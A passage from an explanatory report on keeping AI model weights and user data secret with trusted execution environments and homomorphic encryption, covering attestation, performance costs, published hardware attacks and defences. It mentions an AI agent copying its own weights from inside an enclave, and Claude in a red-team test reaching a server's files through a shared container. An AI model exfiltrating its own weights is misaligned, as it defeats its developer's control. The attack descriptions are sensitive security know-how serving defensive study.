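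To keep the secret from legitimate users as well, the program's owner must ensure that it never reaches their devices' ordinary memory, by keeping it in special hardware or on a separate server. A server resisted Claude for a while in a test by Quarkslab, which gave Claude an Android app that had to authenticate itself to the server. Claude recorded the app's messages and sent them again, but the server rejected them because old messages expired and each new one needed a code that depended on data only the server had. Claude got further only when it noticed that the server was running in a container on the same computer and read the server's files.

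## How does a trusted execution environment hide a running program?

In a trusted execution environment, the processor prevents the machine's administrators, and even its main operating system, from accessing a program's memory. It also sends the developer a signed report identifying the program that is running. NVIDIA has built similar protection into its GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models. On recent hardware with well-configured software, the protection slows a large language model by only a few percent.

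### From an encrypted file to an encrypted answer

Suppose a developer runs a language model on rented machines in a data centre, and a hospital sends it medical records. The developer wants to hide the model's weights from the data centre's operator, and the hospital wants to hide the records from both the operator and the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design that can meet both needs.

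The chip maker burns a secret into each processor at the factory. The processor uses this secret to derive a signing key that ordinary software cannot read. On AMD's server chips, the key also depends on the version of the firmware, the built-in software that manages the hardware, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025). AMD certifies the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Without this key, the operator could write a program that imitates a protected processor and read everything the developer and the hospital sent to it.

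When the operator starts the protected program, the processor encrypts the program's memory with a separate key, so the data is unencrypted only inside the processor chip. The processor also stops other software from accessing that memory, including the hypervisor, which divides one computer into several virtual machines. Without these protections, an administrator could copy the weights and the medical records out of memory with an ordinary debugging tool, and a technician could read them from the memory modules.

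Encrypted memory would protect a malicious program just as well as a legitimate one, so the processor also measures the program while loading it. The measurement is a hash of the memory that holds the program, so changing a single byte changes the hash. Without the hash, an operator could secretly add a line of code that saves the decrypted weights to disk.

The same can happen if the measurement leaves something out. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a system Meta was about to launch. The system loaded some settings after the measurement, and an insider at Meta could have used one of them to load malicious code without changing the hash. Meta now restricts what these settings may contain.

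A hash is worthless if the operator can simply send the expected number, so the processor signs an attestation report with its built-in key. Besides the hash and the firmware version, the report vouches for two further items:

- A public key that the program has just generated inside the enclave. If the report left it out, the operator could forward a genuine report with a public key of its own, and would then be able to read the secrets meant for the enclave.
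- A random number chosen by whoever asked for the report, which proves that the report is new. WhatsApp's system lacked one before the audit. An attacker who broke into one enclave could have kept using its report and stolen keys on a fake server, and read the messages that users sent there.

The developer's key server, which holds the key to the weights, then checks the report. It verifies the signature and the random number, compares the hash with a list of approved programs, and rejects outdated firmware. It must also reject enclaves in debug mode, because the operator can watch what they do. Without the hash comparison, the server would give the key to any program on a genuine chip, including one that the operator wrote to print the weights. The developer must also remove old, flawed versions of the program from the list, because the operator could start one and exploit its flaw.

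If the report passes, the key server encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only the enclave can read it. Until then, the weights stay encrypted on the operator's disks. The program starts out unencrypted, so it can't contain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore design it as a general-purpose loader that can work with different models.

The security of the weights also depends on where the key server runs. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient choice, but the provider, or an intruder in the developer's account, could change the service's rules and decrypt the weights without an enclave. A developer who runs the key server on its own machine avoids this risk, but has to build the server securely and get every check right.

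The enclave can now decrypt the weights and run the model, usually with a GPU, which is a separate chip outside the processor's protection. If the GPU is an ordinary one, the operator could read the weights and the records on their way to it or in its memory.

The hospital can also check an attestation report, then encrypt its records so that only the enclave can read them. To know what the program with the reported hash does, the hospital needs the source code and a way to confirm that it produces exactly that program. Without both, the hospital can't rule out that the developer wrote a program that keeps a copy of the records. The enclave encrypts its answer before sending it back. If the encryption ended at the operator's web server instead, the operator could read every record and answer, although the weights would stay secret.

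### Processes, virtual machines and GPUs

Intel's SGX, the oldest of the widely used technologies, protects part of a single running program by placing it in an enclave. The operating system stays outside, so the developer does not have to trust much code. But code in the enclave cannot call the operating system directly, so programmers have to adapt their software or add a layer that passes on its requests.

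Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Existing software runs in it with few changes, but a flaw anywhere in that operating system can expose the program's secrets. The two technologies are similar for a developer, but SEV-SNP uses a small security processor on the chip to manage keys and reports, while TDX uses a signed software module that runs in a special mode of the main processor.

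| Technology | What it protects | What it shuts out | What the developer must trust inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | Operating system and hypervisor | That part of the program |
| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Hypervisor and the host's operating system | The virtual machine's operating system and everything running on it |
| NVIDIA confidential GPU | Data and computation on the GPU | Hypervisor and the host's operating system | GPU firmware, and the driver in the virtual machine |

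A confidential GPU must be used with a protected virtual machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV as a requirement, and recommends SEV-SNP.

The virtual machine has to check the GPU, because the operator could have installed a fake or altered one. Like the processor, the GPU therefore has a signing key from the factory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that when the GPU starts, its security processor checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware. The NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine then negotiates a shared secret with the GPU. In Meta's system, the virtual machine also obtains a signed report from the GPU, compares it with NVIDIA's reference values, and shuts down if they don't match. In confidential mode, the GPU disables debugging connections and performance counters that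 could leak data.

The checks between the two chips mainly protect the virtual machine from a bad GPU. A fake virtual machine would gain little from connecting to a genuine GPU, because the key server would not have given it the key to the weights.

The developer has to check both chips remotely. Intel points out that this normally takes two attestation services, and offers a combined one with NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a service that checks the evidence from both chips before the virtual machine receives the key to a model.

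The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so data passes between the chips through ordinary memory. The driver encrypts the data with a key it shares with the GPU and places it there, where the operator can see only the encrypted version. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it internally. Nertney and Mandakolathur also describe a newer method that gives the GPU direct access over an encrypted connection, if both chips and any switch between them support it.

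How much the GPU encrypts depends on its generation. Meta notes that the H100 does not encrypt its memory, though it sits in the same package as the processor and is hard to tap. The H100 also doesn't encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. NVIDIA left this encryption out on systems with eight H100 or H200 GPUs to improve performance. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* extends the protection to a whole rack of the following generation, Vera Rubin.

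### What the protection costs

A GPU calculates about as fast in confidential mode as in normal mode, but communicating with it takes longer. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads on the same machine in both modes. Sending the GPU one command took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. A model with 9 billion weights needed about 185 commands to produce one token for each user. The extra sending time added about 2.3 milliseconds to this step, which took 4.5 milliseconds in normal mode, so the model produced a third fewer tokens per second.

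Changes to the software can avoid most of this delay. The software can record a sequence of commands once and then replay it with a single command, and it can copy finished tokens in the background while the GPU keeps working. With unmodified software, a small model on one GPU lost 34–39% of its speed. After these kinds of changes, a model with 72 billion weights lost less than 1% at most settings and 6.5% in the worst case.

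When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them further reduces performance. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1.5% for a model with 229 billion weights on four GPUs, and about 3% on eight. The loss on eight GPUs rose to 14% when answers were short, because processing the prompt, which involves a lot of traffic between GPUs, was then a larger share of the work. For training on eight GPUs, the loss was 10–13%.

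*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger slowdown on a rented Google Cloud machine. Two smaller models lost 15% and 17% of their speed, and users waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token. The researchers did not trace the cause, but unoptimized software is a plausible explanation. The paper advises planning for 15–25% more capacity on similar machines.

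A language model can run inside a trusted execution environment without a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) ran Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights on Intel processors, inside SGX and TDX. This protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased response time by less than 20%. On the H100 GPU, throughput fell by 4–8%, and the loss shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200.

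| Measurement | Hardware | Model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025 | Intel processors, no GPU | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion weights | Under 10% |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | 15% and 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | One B200, unmodified software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Four or eight B200s, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 1.5–3% |
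| NVIDIA, 2026 | B300s | Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 1.0–7.5% |

### Whose secrets the existing systems keep

Apple, Google and Meta use this kind of protection mainly to keep users' data secret from the company that provides the AI service. Hiding the weights is a different goal, because these companies already have the weights of the models they run.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple promises that nobody but the user can access the user's data, but does not extend this promise to the model's weights. At first, the system ran only on Apple's own chips. In 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of it would run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. As well as relying on the enclave there, Apple controls the software outside it, allows nobody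 privileged access to the running machines, and keeps a permanent public record of the software and a tamper-evident ledger of the machines.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that runs Gemini models on data from users' devices without letting Google see it. The servers that receive requests run in virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, but the model runs on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, which have no standard enclave. Google says its "hardened TPU platform" has comparable properties, and it lets no one log in and run commands on the TPUs. In the first release, Google's own service checked the attestation reports and gave approved servers a secret key, and users' devices checked only that a server had this key. Users therefore had to trust Google's check, although Google planned to let outside experts inspect the evidence.

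WhatsApp's Private Processing, which summarizes messages and suggests replies, runs on AMD processors and H100 GPUs. The user's phone checks the attestation report itself, against an AMD root key built into the app. It also checks that Cloudflare, an outside company, has recorded the software's hash in a public log, so Meta can't secretly give one user a different version. Connection requests pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address and makes it hard for Meta to steer a particular person's messages to a compromised machine. Researchers can inspect the code, but Meta keeps the weights and system prompts to itself and publishes only their hashes.

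The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic can hide the users' data, the weights or both. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists securing model weights as one of two main reasons for using such a system. For models with dangerous capabilities, the design could also hide the weights from their own developer, by training the model inside an enclave and never letting an unencrypted copy out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic present the design as a set of principles, not as a description of a running service.

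| System | Hides users' data? | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Yes, including from Apple and Google | Not promised |
| Google Private AI Compute | Yes, including from Google | Not promised |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Yes, including from Meta | From users and researchers, not from Meta |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Optional | Optional, even from the developer |

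### Who and what must still be trusted

All these systems depend on the chip makers. A manufacturer, or anyone who stole its root key, could certify fake processors as genuine, and the key server would then send those processors the key to the weights. Meta does not try to prevent attacks that involve collusion with its hardware suppliers. NCC Group (2025), which reviewed WhatsApp's system, concluded that its guarantees depend mainly on AMD's and NVIDIA's technology. Apple reduces this dependence in Google's data centres by requiring at least two independent vendors to vouch for the most sensitive components.

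Firmware needs regular updates because researchers keep finding attacks on older versions. Before the audit, WhatsApp's app accepted whatever version number the firmware reported, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer one. The app now reads the version from AMD's signed certificate, which the firmware can't forge.

The code inside the enclave can leak secrets through a bug or a careless log entry. Meta therefore lets a log message leave only if its engineers have approved the message's form in advance. The code may also send data out by design. When WhatsApp's AI needs current information, it sends a web search query unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search engine. Meta allows at most five queries per prompt, each no longer than 100 characters. It doesn't attach the user's identity to them, and users can turn searches off.

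The interface with the host is another weak point, because the enclave gets its files, its network connection and its description of the hardware from the host. Trail of Bits found that a malicious host could have described an invented device to WhatsApp's virtual machine, which would then have given that device access to protected memory. Meta's start-up code now checks these descriptions. Trail of Bits found 28 issues in all, eight of them serious. Meta fully fixed 16, partly fixed four, and did not fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to the way Meta had built and deployed the system, not to the idea of an enclave, and expects the same problems in other systems.

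An enclave also doesn't hide the program's memory from the program itself. Any code with enough privileges inside the virtual machine can read the decrypted weights. If an AI agent's command line runs in the same virtual machine as its model, the agent may be able to copy its own weights, even though the data centre's operator can't. The developer can prevent this by running the agent's tools on a different machine.

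## How have trusted execution environments been broken?

Researchers have broken all the widely used trusted execution environments, some of them many times. The attacks require different kinds of access. An attacker who controls the operating system or the hypervisor can watch how an enclave uses memory and exploit flaws in the processor. One who also controls the start-up firmware can interfere before the protection is in place. Someone who can open the server can tap the connection to its memory with a device that costs less than $1,000. Chip makers repair flaws that software can exploit, but they do not plan to stop attacks on the memory connection, because their security guarantees exclude physical attacks.

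### Reading a secret from page faults

The operating system can't read an enclave's memory, but it still manages that memory in pages, which are blocks of usually 4,096 bytes. When a program tries to use a page that the operating system has marked as absent, the processor pauses the program and reports which page the program tried to use. This is called a page fault, and ordinary computers routinely use it to fetch data from disk. Xu, Cui and Peinado showed in 2015 that a malicious operating system can use page faults to spy on a protected program.

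Suppose an enclave raises a number x to a secret power. The standard method goes through the secret bit by bit, squaring the running result each time and then multiplying it by x if the bit is 1. The squaring code, the multiplication code and the loop that calls them are on three different memory pages.

1. The operating system marks every page as absent except the one in use.
2. When the program moves to another page, the processor reports that page.
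3. The operating system writes the page down, makes it available, marks the previous one as absent and lets the program continue.

If the secret is 11, or 1011 in binary, the operating system records square, multiply, square, square, multiply, square, multiply. A square followed by a multiplication means 1 and a square alone means 0, so the record gives 1011. The attacker has found the secret through a side channel, without decrypting anything. The hypervisor of a protected virtual machine can often use a similar side channel.

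A language model running on an ordinary processor could leak its prompts this way. It first looks up each token in a table. In the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, each token's row has 4,096 two-byte numbers and fills about two pages of memory, so the pages the model reads identify the token. The weights are less exposed, because the model reads nearly all of them in the same order whatever the prompt.

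### Values left in the cache

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, where it can read a value in about a nanosecond. Reading from main memory takes roughly a hundred times longer. To save more time, the processor may also start calculating with a value before it has checked whether the program is allowed to have it. If the check fails, the processor throws the result away, but the calculation may already have changed what is in the cache.

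Foreshadow, an attack that researchers disclosed in 2018, could read the memory of SGX enclaves. The attacker's code tried to read a byte of enclave memory on a page marked as absent. The processor eventually blocked the read, but if the byte was in its fastest cache, it briefly let the code use the byte first. The code used it to choose which of 256 locations in its own memory to load. If the byte was 107, the code for the letter k, it loaded location 107. The attacker then timed reads from all 256 locations, and only number 107 was fast, because it was now in the cache. The researchers recovered Intel's attestation keys this way. Intel released updates that clear the cache when the processor leaves an enclave, and changed the design of later chips.

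*SKYFALL*, published in November 2026 by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, describes a related attack on AMD processors. These processors can store a value in one of several cache slots, and they predict which slot from a short hash of the address. Two addresses can have the same hash. The attacker makes a protected virtual machine fail to start, which leaves part of its saved state in the cache. The attacker then reads an address of their own with a matching hash. The processor briefly uses the virtual machine's value instead of the attacker's, and the attacker infers that value from timing.

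The team recovered a disk-encryption key this way, though it had altered the test machine to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team said a real attacker could instead advance the virtual machine in tiny steps until the key reached the registers. For an AI developer, losing a disk key may be as bad as losing the weights, since the operator already has the encrypted weights on its disks.

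### Attacks on start-up and firmware

AMD's SEV-SNP relies on a table that lists each memory page's owner and permitted access. The chip's security processor fills in this table when the server starts. *Mior* (2026), from ETH Zurich, describes how an attacker can redirect these writes to a device such as a graphics card. The security processor appears to read the values back to check them, and the card can return them, so start-up finishes without an error. But part of the real table stays blank, including the entry that protects the table itself.

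The hypervisor can then rewrite the table. In the team's tests, the hypervisor switched on debugging for a protected virtual machine, then read and changed that machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. The team also copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless one. The team tested one current chip, an EPYC 9135.

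Mior requires control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. AMD's threat model assumes that the attacker has this control, so AMD treats both Mior and Skyfall as flaws to repair. Its fixes are dated August 12, but The Hacker News reports that AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior.

Updates help only if a customer can tell whether a machine has them. AMD tries to guarantee this with a chain of hashes. Each chip contains a secret root seed, S₂₅₅, and calculates the others from it:

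Sᵢ₋₁ = H(Sᵢ)

Firmware version v gets a signing key derived from Sᵥ. Because nobody can reverse the hash function H, an attacker who takes over old firmware can't calculate a newer version's key.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP. They installed old firmware and exploited a flaw in how the security processor decrypts it, which let them run their own code on that processor. The root seed is stored in fuses, tiny parts of the chip that the manufacturer sets permanently. AMD had blocked reading these fuses but had not properly blocked writing to fuses, so the researchers could burn in their own public key, after which the chip accepted malicious firmware with a high version number. They also found a way to recover the seed one bit at a time through a side channel.

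Anyone who has the root seed can calculate the signing key for every firmware version. A check like WhatsApp's, which reads the version from AMD's signed certificate, can't detect a forgery made with one of these keys because the key is genuine. An update can't replace a seed that is fixed in the chip.

AMD had mentioned the decryption flaw in a 2021 security bulletin without technical details, so Shen and Qin had to reverse engineer the firmware to find out what it was. AI agents have become good at reverse engineering, so attackers may need less time in future to turn a vague bulletin into a working attack.

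### Why encrypted memory still leaks

A server's memory modules are separate from the processor, and all data between them passes over a set of wires called the memory bus. The usual way to encrypt this data on servers, AES-XTS, turns a block of data P into a ciphertext C like this:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

E is encryption with a secret key, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and T is a value that depends only on a key and the memory address. Nothing in the formula changes with time, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext.

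An observer who can't decrypt a program's memory can still compare the ciphertexts stored there. If the program keeps the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address, the observer might see ciphertext A, then B, then A again. The first and third answers were then the same and the second was different, so an observer who learns any one of them another way knows all three. In 2024, an attack called HyperTheft used comparisons of this kind to extract a neural network's weights.

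With a cryptographic key, the comparison can reveal everything. In the signature method ECDSA, the signer picks a new secret number k for each signature, which consists of two public numbers, r and s:

s = (z + r·d) / k (mod n)

Here d is the private key, z is the hash of the message and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k can solve for the private key:

d = (s·k − z) / r (mod n)

Signing programs often process k a few bits at a time and look up a precomputed result for each group in a table. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 look-ups. An attacker who knows which ciphertext belongs to which entry learns four bits of k from each look-up. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, used such a mapping to recover an Intel attestation key from a single signature.

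### Four cheap devices

An attacker puts a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. A passive interposer only reads the memory traffic, while an active one changes it.

| Attack | Type and cost | Memory | Products affected | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Active, under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reading and writing any SGX-protected memory |
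| WireTap, 2025 | Passive, under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | A key for signing false SGX reports |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Passive, under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop, 2026 | Active, $159 in parts | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Control of protected TDX memory and false TDX measurements |

Battering RAM, an attack that KU Leuven developed with the University of Birmingham, makes two memory addresses point to the same location in a memory module. This lets the attacker reach protected data through an address the processor does not guard. Another attack, WireTap, took less than 45 minutes to produce a signing key, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

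TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Their board could monitor only one of a server's many memory channels, so they changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also kept emptying the processor's cache, which forced the enclave to fetch its data over the bus. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reports that the attack takes three minutes.

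*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that works because a processor can't check whether encrypted data is current. An interposer causes an error when the processor writes to memory and blocks the wire on which the memory module would report the error. The module ignores the write, so the old contents stay in place and decrypt correctly the next time the processor reads them.

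On Intel TDX, trusted firmware keeps an encrypted table of which memory belongs to which virtual machine. When the firmware writes blank entries to start a new part of this table, the DDRop attack drops those writes, so entries the attacker prepared earlier remain. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory. It can't write a chosen value into another virtual machine's memory, because it lacks that machine's key. But any change to the victim's encrypted settings makes them decrypt to random noise, which switches on the debug setting half the time. The attacker then copies the victim's memory in unencrypted form and restores the original settings.

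### What a stolen attestation key is worth

Stealing an attestation key can do more harm than breaking into one enclave, because the key can expose the secrets of developers who never used the machine it came from. Chuang and colleagues took such a key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign SGX or TDX reports on an unprotected computer.

A false report of this kind passes every check that a developer's key server makes, so the server sends the attacker the key to the model's weights, even if the developer's program has no mistakes. The chip maker can revoke an attestation key it knows was stolen, but a careful thief gives it no reason to suspect a theft.

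A protected GPU does not prevent this. TEE.fail used a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer to get a language-model front end and a programming tool through NVIDIA's attestation while both ran without protection. The interposers in the table tap a server's ordinary memory modules, not the memory inside a GPU package, but an attacker who can forge reports does not need to tap the GPU.

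Blockchain networks suffered the most direct damage in these tests, because some let anyone's computer join if it has a valid report. The WireTap team used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network, which runs private contracts in SGX, and received a secret that all the network's machines share. The TEE.fail team extracted the network's master key directly from a machine's enclave, without a forged report.

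Even a genuine attestation report identifies only the software, not where it runs. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on diversion attacks, which redirect a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine. The team tested seven ways of tying a report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. WhatsApp's Private Processing is among the affected systems.

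### Are physical attacks the chip makers' problem?

Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that such attacks are outside the protection its memory encryption offers, citing a 2021 paper in which it had already said so. It declined to list the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel kept the same position for DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations either, for the same reason.

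Intel recommended an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, available on its newer server chips, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode prevents an attacker from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but DDRop shows that the attacker can still start a malicious virtual machine of their own and give it a false measurement.

The companies' position is consistent, but it covers less than many buyers expect. A passive interposer only reads the traffic between chips, and the Confidential Computing Consortium expects enclaves to withstand that kind of attack.

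The owner of a data centre may want to steal the weights of a model that a developer runs there. An outsider would have to get into the building, open the right server and take over its operating system, but the owner can already do all of this. Taking the server offline for a few minutes looks like routine maintenance, and $1,000 is very little compared with the cost of training a large model. Excluding physical attacks from the threat model therefore removes most of the protection against the owner. The owner still has to tamper with hardware, which leaves evidence that an independent inspector could find.

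The exclusion is more reasonable for a developer who rents from a large cloud company and mainly fears a dishonest employee. The company can lock its server rooms, film them, and give different people access to the racks and to the software. But De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that DDRop needs only one short visit, after which the attacker works entirely in software. A contractor could install the board, someone could plant it during delivery, or a government could demand access.

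### Defences and what they cost

Programmers can remove the page-fault leak from the earlier example with constant-time code, which performs the same steps whatever the secret is. The enclave would multiply after every squaring and discard the product when the bit is 0. It would then do two operations per bit instead of an average of one and a half, which is a third more work. But constant-time code does not hide the values themselves. TEE.fail extracted signing keys from the constant-time ECDSA code of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in an AMD virtual machine. AMD's ciphertext hiding did not prevent this, because it stops the hypervisor from seeing encrypted memory but does not stop someone who taps the memory bus.

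Memory addresses need their own protection. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, describes Membuster, an attack that exploits the fact that the bus carries addresses unencrypted. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) reports that they recovered the English words a user had looked up in a protected dictionary program.

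Oblivious RAM hides memory access patterns by moving data after every use. A common version stores the data in a tree, assigns each item to a random leaf and keeps the item somewhere on the path from that leaf to the root. To read an item, the program reads the whole path, assigns the item a new random leaf and writes the path back with fresh encryption. An observer sees only random paths, even when the program reads the same item twice. The program must also hide its list of which item belongs to which leaf.

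For Llama 2's table of 32,000 tokens, such a tree has 16 levels. With four rows at each point, every look-up reads 64 rows and writes 64 back, instead of reading one. This moves about a megabyte of data, which is small next to the 14 gigabytes of weights that the model reads to produce a token. In a database where every step depends on secret data, every step would have this overhead.

Changing the encryption would remove the cause of WireTap and TEE.fail. Intel's older SGX for personal computers gave every write a fresh ciphertext. To do that, the processor has to keep a counter for each piece of memory and prevent anyone from restoring old counters, which takes extra storage and memory accesses. Intel dropped this method on servers when it raised protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The older SGX has since disappeared from personal computers, partly for performance reasons,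 and *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Intel has told the TEE.fail team that an update can't change the encryption in existing chips.

*SecDDR* (2022) proposes protecting the connection instead. The processor and each memory module agree on a new key whenever the server starts, and use it to authenticate the traffic between them. Manufacturers would have to add secret keys and encryption circuits to memory modules, and customers would have to trust those manufacturers too. Someone monitoring the bus could still see the pattern of reads and writes.

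A sealed enclosure can protect a server from physical tampering. Banks already use encryption devices that are wrapped in a fine wire mesh and erase their keys if anyone cuts it. Doing this for AI servers is harder, because one with eight GPUs can draw about 10 kilowatts and needs a lot of cooling, and technicians have to replace broken parts. A cheaper seal that only shows whether someone has opened the server requires an inspector who doesn't work for the owner.

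Most current efforts tie attestation to a known location. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept reports only from machines in secure data centres, or from a list of specific processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) calls the goal "data center execution assurance", and *TEE Anchor* has an organisation vouch for its machines. Intel says platform owners can already use certificates to show which machines they control. These methods would stop an attacker from using a stolen key on a computer at home. But they require the developer to trust the data centre's operator again, so they can't protect a model from a customer who insists on running it on their own premises.

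## Can a program run while it stays encrypted?

An enclave has to decrypt a program before the processor can run it, and most attacks on enclaves exploit this. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) avoids the problem because the machine computes on encrypted numbers and never has the key. But only the key holder can read the results, and the computation is thousands of times slower. Secure multi-party computation instead splits the secret among several machines. It is about as slow, and it protects nothing if the machines' operators work together.

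### Arithmetic on unreadable numbers

*Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) traces the idea of FHE to 1978. Gentry found the first working scheme in 2009, and the article explains the principle with a simpler one that uses only whole numbers. The version below encrypts decimal digits instead of the bits he used, with 1001 as the secret key.

To encrypt a digit, the key holder adds a random multiple of 10, which leaves the last digit unchanged, and then a random multiple of the key:

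```
3  →  3 + 10 + 57 × 1001 = 57,070
2  →  2 + 20 + 84 × 1001 = 84,106
```

To decrypt a number, the key holder divides it by 1001 and keeps the last digit of the remainder. For 57,070, the remainder is 13, so the decrypted digit is 3.

A machine without the key can still calculate with the encrypted numbers:

```
57,070 + 84,106 = 141,176          remainder  35  →  5
57,070 × 84,106 = 4,799,929,420    remainder 286  →  6
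```

The machine has computed 3 + 2 and 3 × 2 without access to any of the digits. Addition and multiplication are enough for any program, because programs reduce to AND and NOT gates. For bits x and y, x AND y is xy, and NOT x is 1 − x.

The small remainders, 13 and 22, are called noise and protect the key. Without them, both encrypted numbers would be exact multiples of 1001, and anyone could find the key as a common divisor. Real keys must be much longer. With Gentry's example settings and a security parameter of 100, a single encrypted bit would fill more than a gigabyte. Current systems for language models use a more compact scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted block. CKKS relies on structured LWE, so the recent attacks on structured lattices are relevant to it, although none is practical.

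### Refreshing the noise

Noise grows with every operation. In the example, addition raised it to 35 and multiplication raised it to 286. If the machine multiplies the last result by the encrypted 3 again, the noise becomes 286 × 13 = 3,718, which is larger than the key. Dividing by the key then leaves a remainder of 715, so decryption gives 5 instead of the correct last digit, 8.

A longer key only delays the failure. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an open-source FHE system for the language model Llama 3. Their settings allow at most 37 multiplications in a row, but some of the model's functions together require about 1,290.

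Decryption removes noise, but the machine doesn't have the key. Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, is to give the machine an encrypted copy of the key. The machine then runs the decryption procedure as an encrypted computation, with the noisy number and the encrypted key as inputs. The result is a new encryption of the same digit, and its noise comes only from the steps of the decryption procedure. This works if the procedure is short enough that its noise leaves room for at least one more operation. It is usually most convenient to encrypt the key with itself. Gentry knew of no attack on this for his scheme, but it is hard to prove that it is safe.

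### The program as the encrypted data

So far the program has been readable on the machine that runs it. To hide the program as well, its owner can encrypt it and have the machine run a public interpreter U, which takes a program P and an input x and computes P(x). Running U on the encrypted P and an input x produces an encryption of P(x).

The delivery-fee program from the beginning of this report is a simple case. Suppose the fixed charge is 3 and the rate is 2 per kilogram. The machine receives these numbers as 57,070 and 84,106, along with the public instruction to multiply the rate by the weight and add the fixed charge. For a parcel of two kilograms it computes

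57,070 + 2 × 84,106 = 225,282

The owner divides by 1001, gets a remainder of 57, and reads off a fee of 7. The prices and the fee stay hidden from the machine.

An interpreter for arbitrary programs is much less efficient. The next instruction and the memory location it uses are encrypted, so the interpreter has to process all the possibilities at every step. Whether the program has finished is also encrypted, so the owner must fix the number of steps in advance. Neural networks largely avoid this overhead because they perform the same additions and multiplications whatever their weights are. The network's public structure can serve as the interpreter, with the encrypted weights as the program.

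Someone who runs an encrypted program can't read its answers, as they could with an obfuscated program. If Maria encrypted her password checker and installed it on the safe, it would produce an encrypted "Welcome" that the visitor couldn't read. She couldn't give the visitor the key, because it would also decrypt the program and its passwords. Obfuscating a small decryption program could solve this, but as described earlier, obfuscation is still far too slow.

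FHE therefore suits a developer who rents machines from a data centre. The data centre runs the encrypted model, and the developer decrypts the answers and passes them on to customers. The developer would also need a way to check that the data centre ran the right computation, such as a zero-knowledge proof. Customers cannot use the model this way without contacting the developer, who must decrypt each answer.

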